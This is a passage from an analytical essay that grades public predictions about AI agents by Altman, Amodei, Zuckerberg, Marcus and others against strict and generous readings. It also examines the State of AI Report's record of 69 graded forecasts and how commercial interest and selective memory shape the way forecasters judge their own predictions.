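The remark still has two readings. If he meant that agents had barely improved, he was wrong, since METR's 50% time horizon for the leading models went from at least 16 hours in March to about 40 hours in September. If he meant that improvement hadn't *sped up*, METR's public figures support him, because their doubling time didn't clearly shorten during 2026. Someone who had planned for even faster improvement could be disappointed although agents got much better in four months. His word was "accelerated", which favours the second reading, but the headline reported it as slow progress.

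Zuckerberg then predicted that Meta would begin to see more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months, which makes the deadline 2 January 2027. The strict reading would need a figure for "more significant", and he gave none. On the generous reading, the early popularity of Meta's Muse agent might count as a benefit. However, he was talking about a reorganisation meant to make Meta's own work more efficient, and a popular app isn't evidence of greater efficiency.

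### Grading the sceptics

Sceptics' predictions should be judged by the same standard. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, told Newport that the language models behind these agents would never be able to deliver what companies had promised for 2025. He called the products "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools".

The generous reading of the prediction is that agents built on language models won't become dependable general-purpose workers. This has held so far, since the best set-up on ShellBench completes only 67% of everyday errands. The strict reading is that such agents won't do any of the things promised, which is already false because Weil promised restaurant reservations and Google's agent has made one for a reviewer.

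Predicting "never" has the same fault as predicting "soon", because neither sets a date by which the prediction can be judged. Marcus could also attribute a later success to better software around the model, so a fair test would have to specify in advance what counts as the same technology.

Newport was right that 2025 produced no equivalent of Claude Code for other jobs, but Anthropic launched Cowork, which applies the same approach to office files, in January 2026. Newport also proposed that people stop reacting to predictions and respond only to what AI can already do. This is good advice for someone deciding which product to buy today. But an employer who followed it when planning next year's staffing would be assuming that agents won't improve, and assuming no change was less accurate than the median forecast on six of the seven numerical questions in the 2025 survey.

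One correct forecast reveals little about how reliable a forecaster is. Greenblatt correctly expected AI to write less than 90% of Anthropic's code, but his forecast of how much AI would speed up research in 2026 was probably too low. Karpathy estimated that agents able to do an employee's job were a decade away, a forecast that won't come due until the mid-2030s.

### A record of 69 predictions

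A handful of famous statements can't show how often predictions about AI come true. The State of AI Report has a longer record, with about ten predictions a year since 2018, nearly all meant to be checkable within twelve months. By its 2026 edition it had graded 69:

| Verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 33 | 48% |
| Partial | 13 | 19% |
| Miss | 23 | 33% |

A partial means that the prediction was right in direction but failed a specific condition. With half credit for those, the score is 57%.

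The State of AI Report team grades its own predictions, and some of its grades are lenient. In 2021 it predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy at the time, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. It counted this as a hit because a Google model scored 89.53% with about a fifth. It gave partial credit to a prediction about an election investigation, explaining "Not yet, but there's still time." Despite its rule against changing the wording, it also broadened a prediction that an AI company would acquire a chip company to "acquires or builds", then marked it as a hit without naming an acquisition. Regrading these three as misses would lower the strict score from 48% to 45% and the half-credit score from 57% to 54%, so the lenient grades don't change the record much.

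The bigger problem is that the predictions have no probabilities. If each had a 30% chance of coming true, we would expect about 21 hits, so 33 would be impressive, but it would be disappointing if each had a 60% chance. The team argues that most of its predictions are of unlikely events, and many are, but its prediction that challengers would fail to dent NVIDIA's market position was a safer one. Without another forecaster's answers to the same questions, we can't tell how much skill the 48% represents.

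About five of the 30 predictions from 2023 to 2025 concern the work of agents. One was a hit, because a workshop accepted a paper written by an AI system. Two, on scientific discovery and cyberattacks, were partial hits. Two were misses, including the prediction about a large retailer's sales through agents. This sample is too small to show whether predictions about agents do worse than others.

### Which claims failed most often

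| Prediction | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents join the workforce in 2025 | Miss | Hit |
| Weil: ChatGPT does everyday chores in 2025 | Miss | Hit |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code within six months | Miss | Miss |
| Amodei: AI writes essentially all code within a year | Miss | Partial |
| OpenAI: a research intern by September 2026 | Miss | Hit |
| Gartner: over 40% of agent projects cancelled by the end of 2027 | Open | Open |
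| Zuckerberg: greater benefits by early January 2027 | No measure | Open |
| Marcus: agents never deliver what companies promised | Miss | Holds so far |

All five predictions from AI companies miss on the strict reading, but three are hits on the generous one. The readings that were hits require an agent to do something sometimes, in one field or with help, while those that missed require it to do the work dependably, without help or across the economy. Executives were therefore mostly right about what agents would be able to demonstrate but too early in predicting reliable, widespread use.

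The State of AI Report also finds that its misses were mostly about timing. For example, it predicted in 2018 that access to Asian chip makers would become part of the US–China trade war within a year, and this happened by 2022. In its predictions from 2018 to 2024, it did worst on investment and geopolitics (38% each, counting half credit) and best on industry (75%). Many of its industry predictions needed only one company to do something, which is much easier than changing how most companies work, so this result doesn't contradict the executives' poor record on adoption.

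### Interest and selective memory

Altman, Weil and Amodei all sell agents, and their predictions were all too early. If commercial interest explained this, people who don't sell agents should have made fewer such errors, but the evidence is mixed. Superforecasters, who had nothing to sell, were too cautious about METR's time horizons. The State of AI Report's team doesn't make agents either, but its timing errors also tended to be early.

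Zuckerberg's case is the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation of the public predictions. His executives formed their expectations in private, about another company's tool, and Meta stood to lose a great deal if they were wrong. People inside the industry evidently believed much of what they said in public.

People's interests show more clearly in how they grade predictions afterwards. Amodei called a missed prediction "absolutely true", and Greenblatt was more worried by Amodei's reluctance to admit the error than by the error itself. OpenAI set the definition for its own research intern, made the measurements and announced the result. Analysts have interests too. Gartner's announcement about cancelled projects ends by directing clients to its guidance on avoiding failure.

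AI predictions have a bad reputation partly because people remember the misses more than the successes, but the misses are real. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 29 people with one failed prediction each, 12 of them from 2016 to 2025. The list includes only failures, so it can't show how often such predictions fail. The State of AI Report publishes its successes too, and a third of its predictions were misses. Altman's and Amodei's statements are also famous partly because they were bold, so they probably failed more often than the industry's more cautious predictions.

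Quoting predictions in full helps some forecasters more than others. Altman said "may", so his prediction was less confident than its critics remember. Amodei said "may" when predicting that AI would write essentially all code, but not when predicting that it would write 90%, so his main prediction fails even when quoted in full.

Forecasters can remember their predictions selectively, in ways that favour themselves. In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That may be fair for his long-range expectations, but a year or two is several times as long as the three to six months he gave for AI to be writing 90% of the code.
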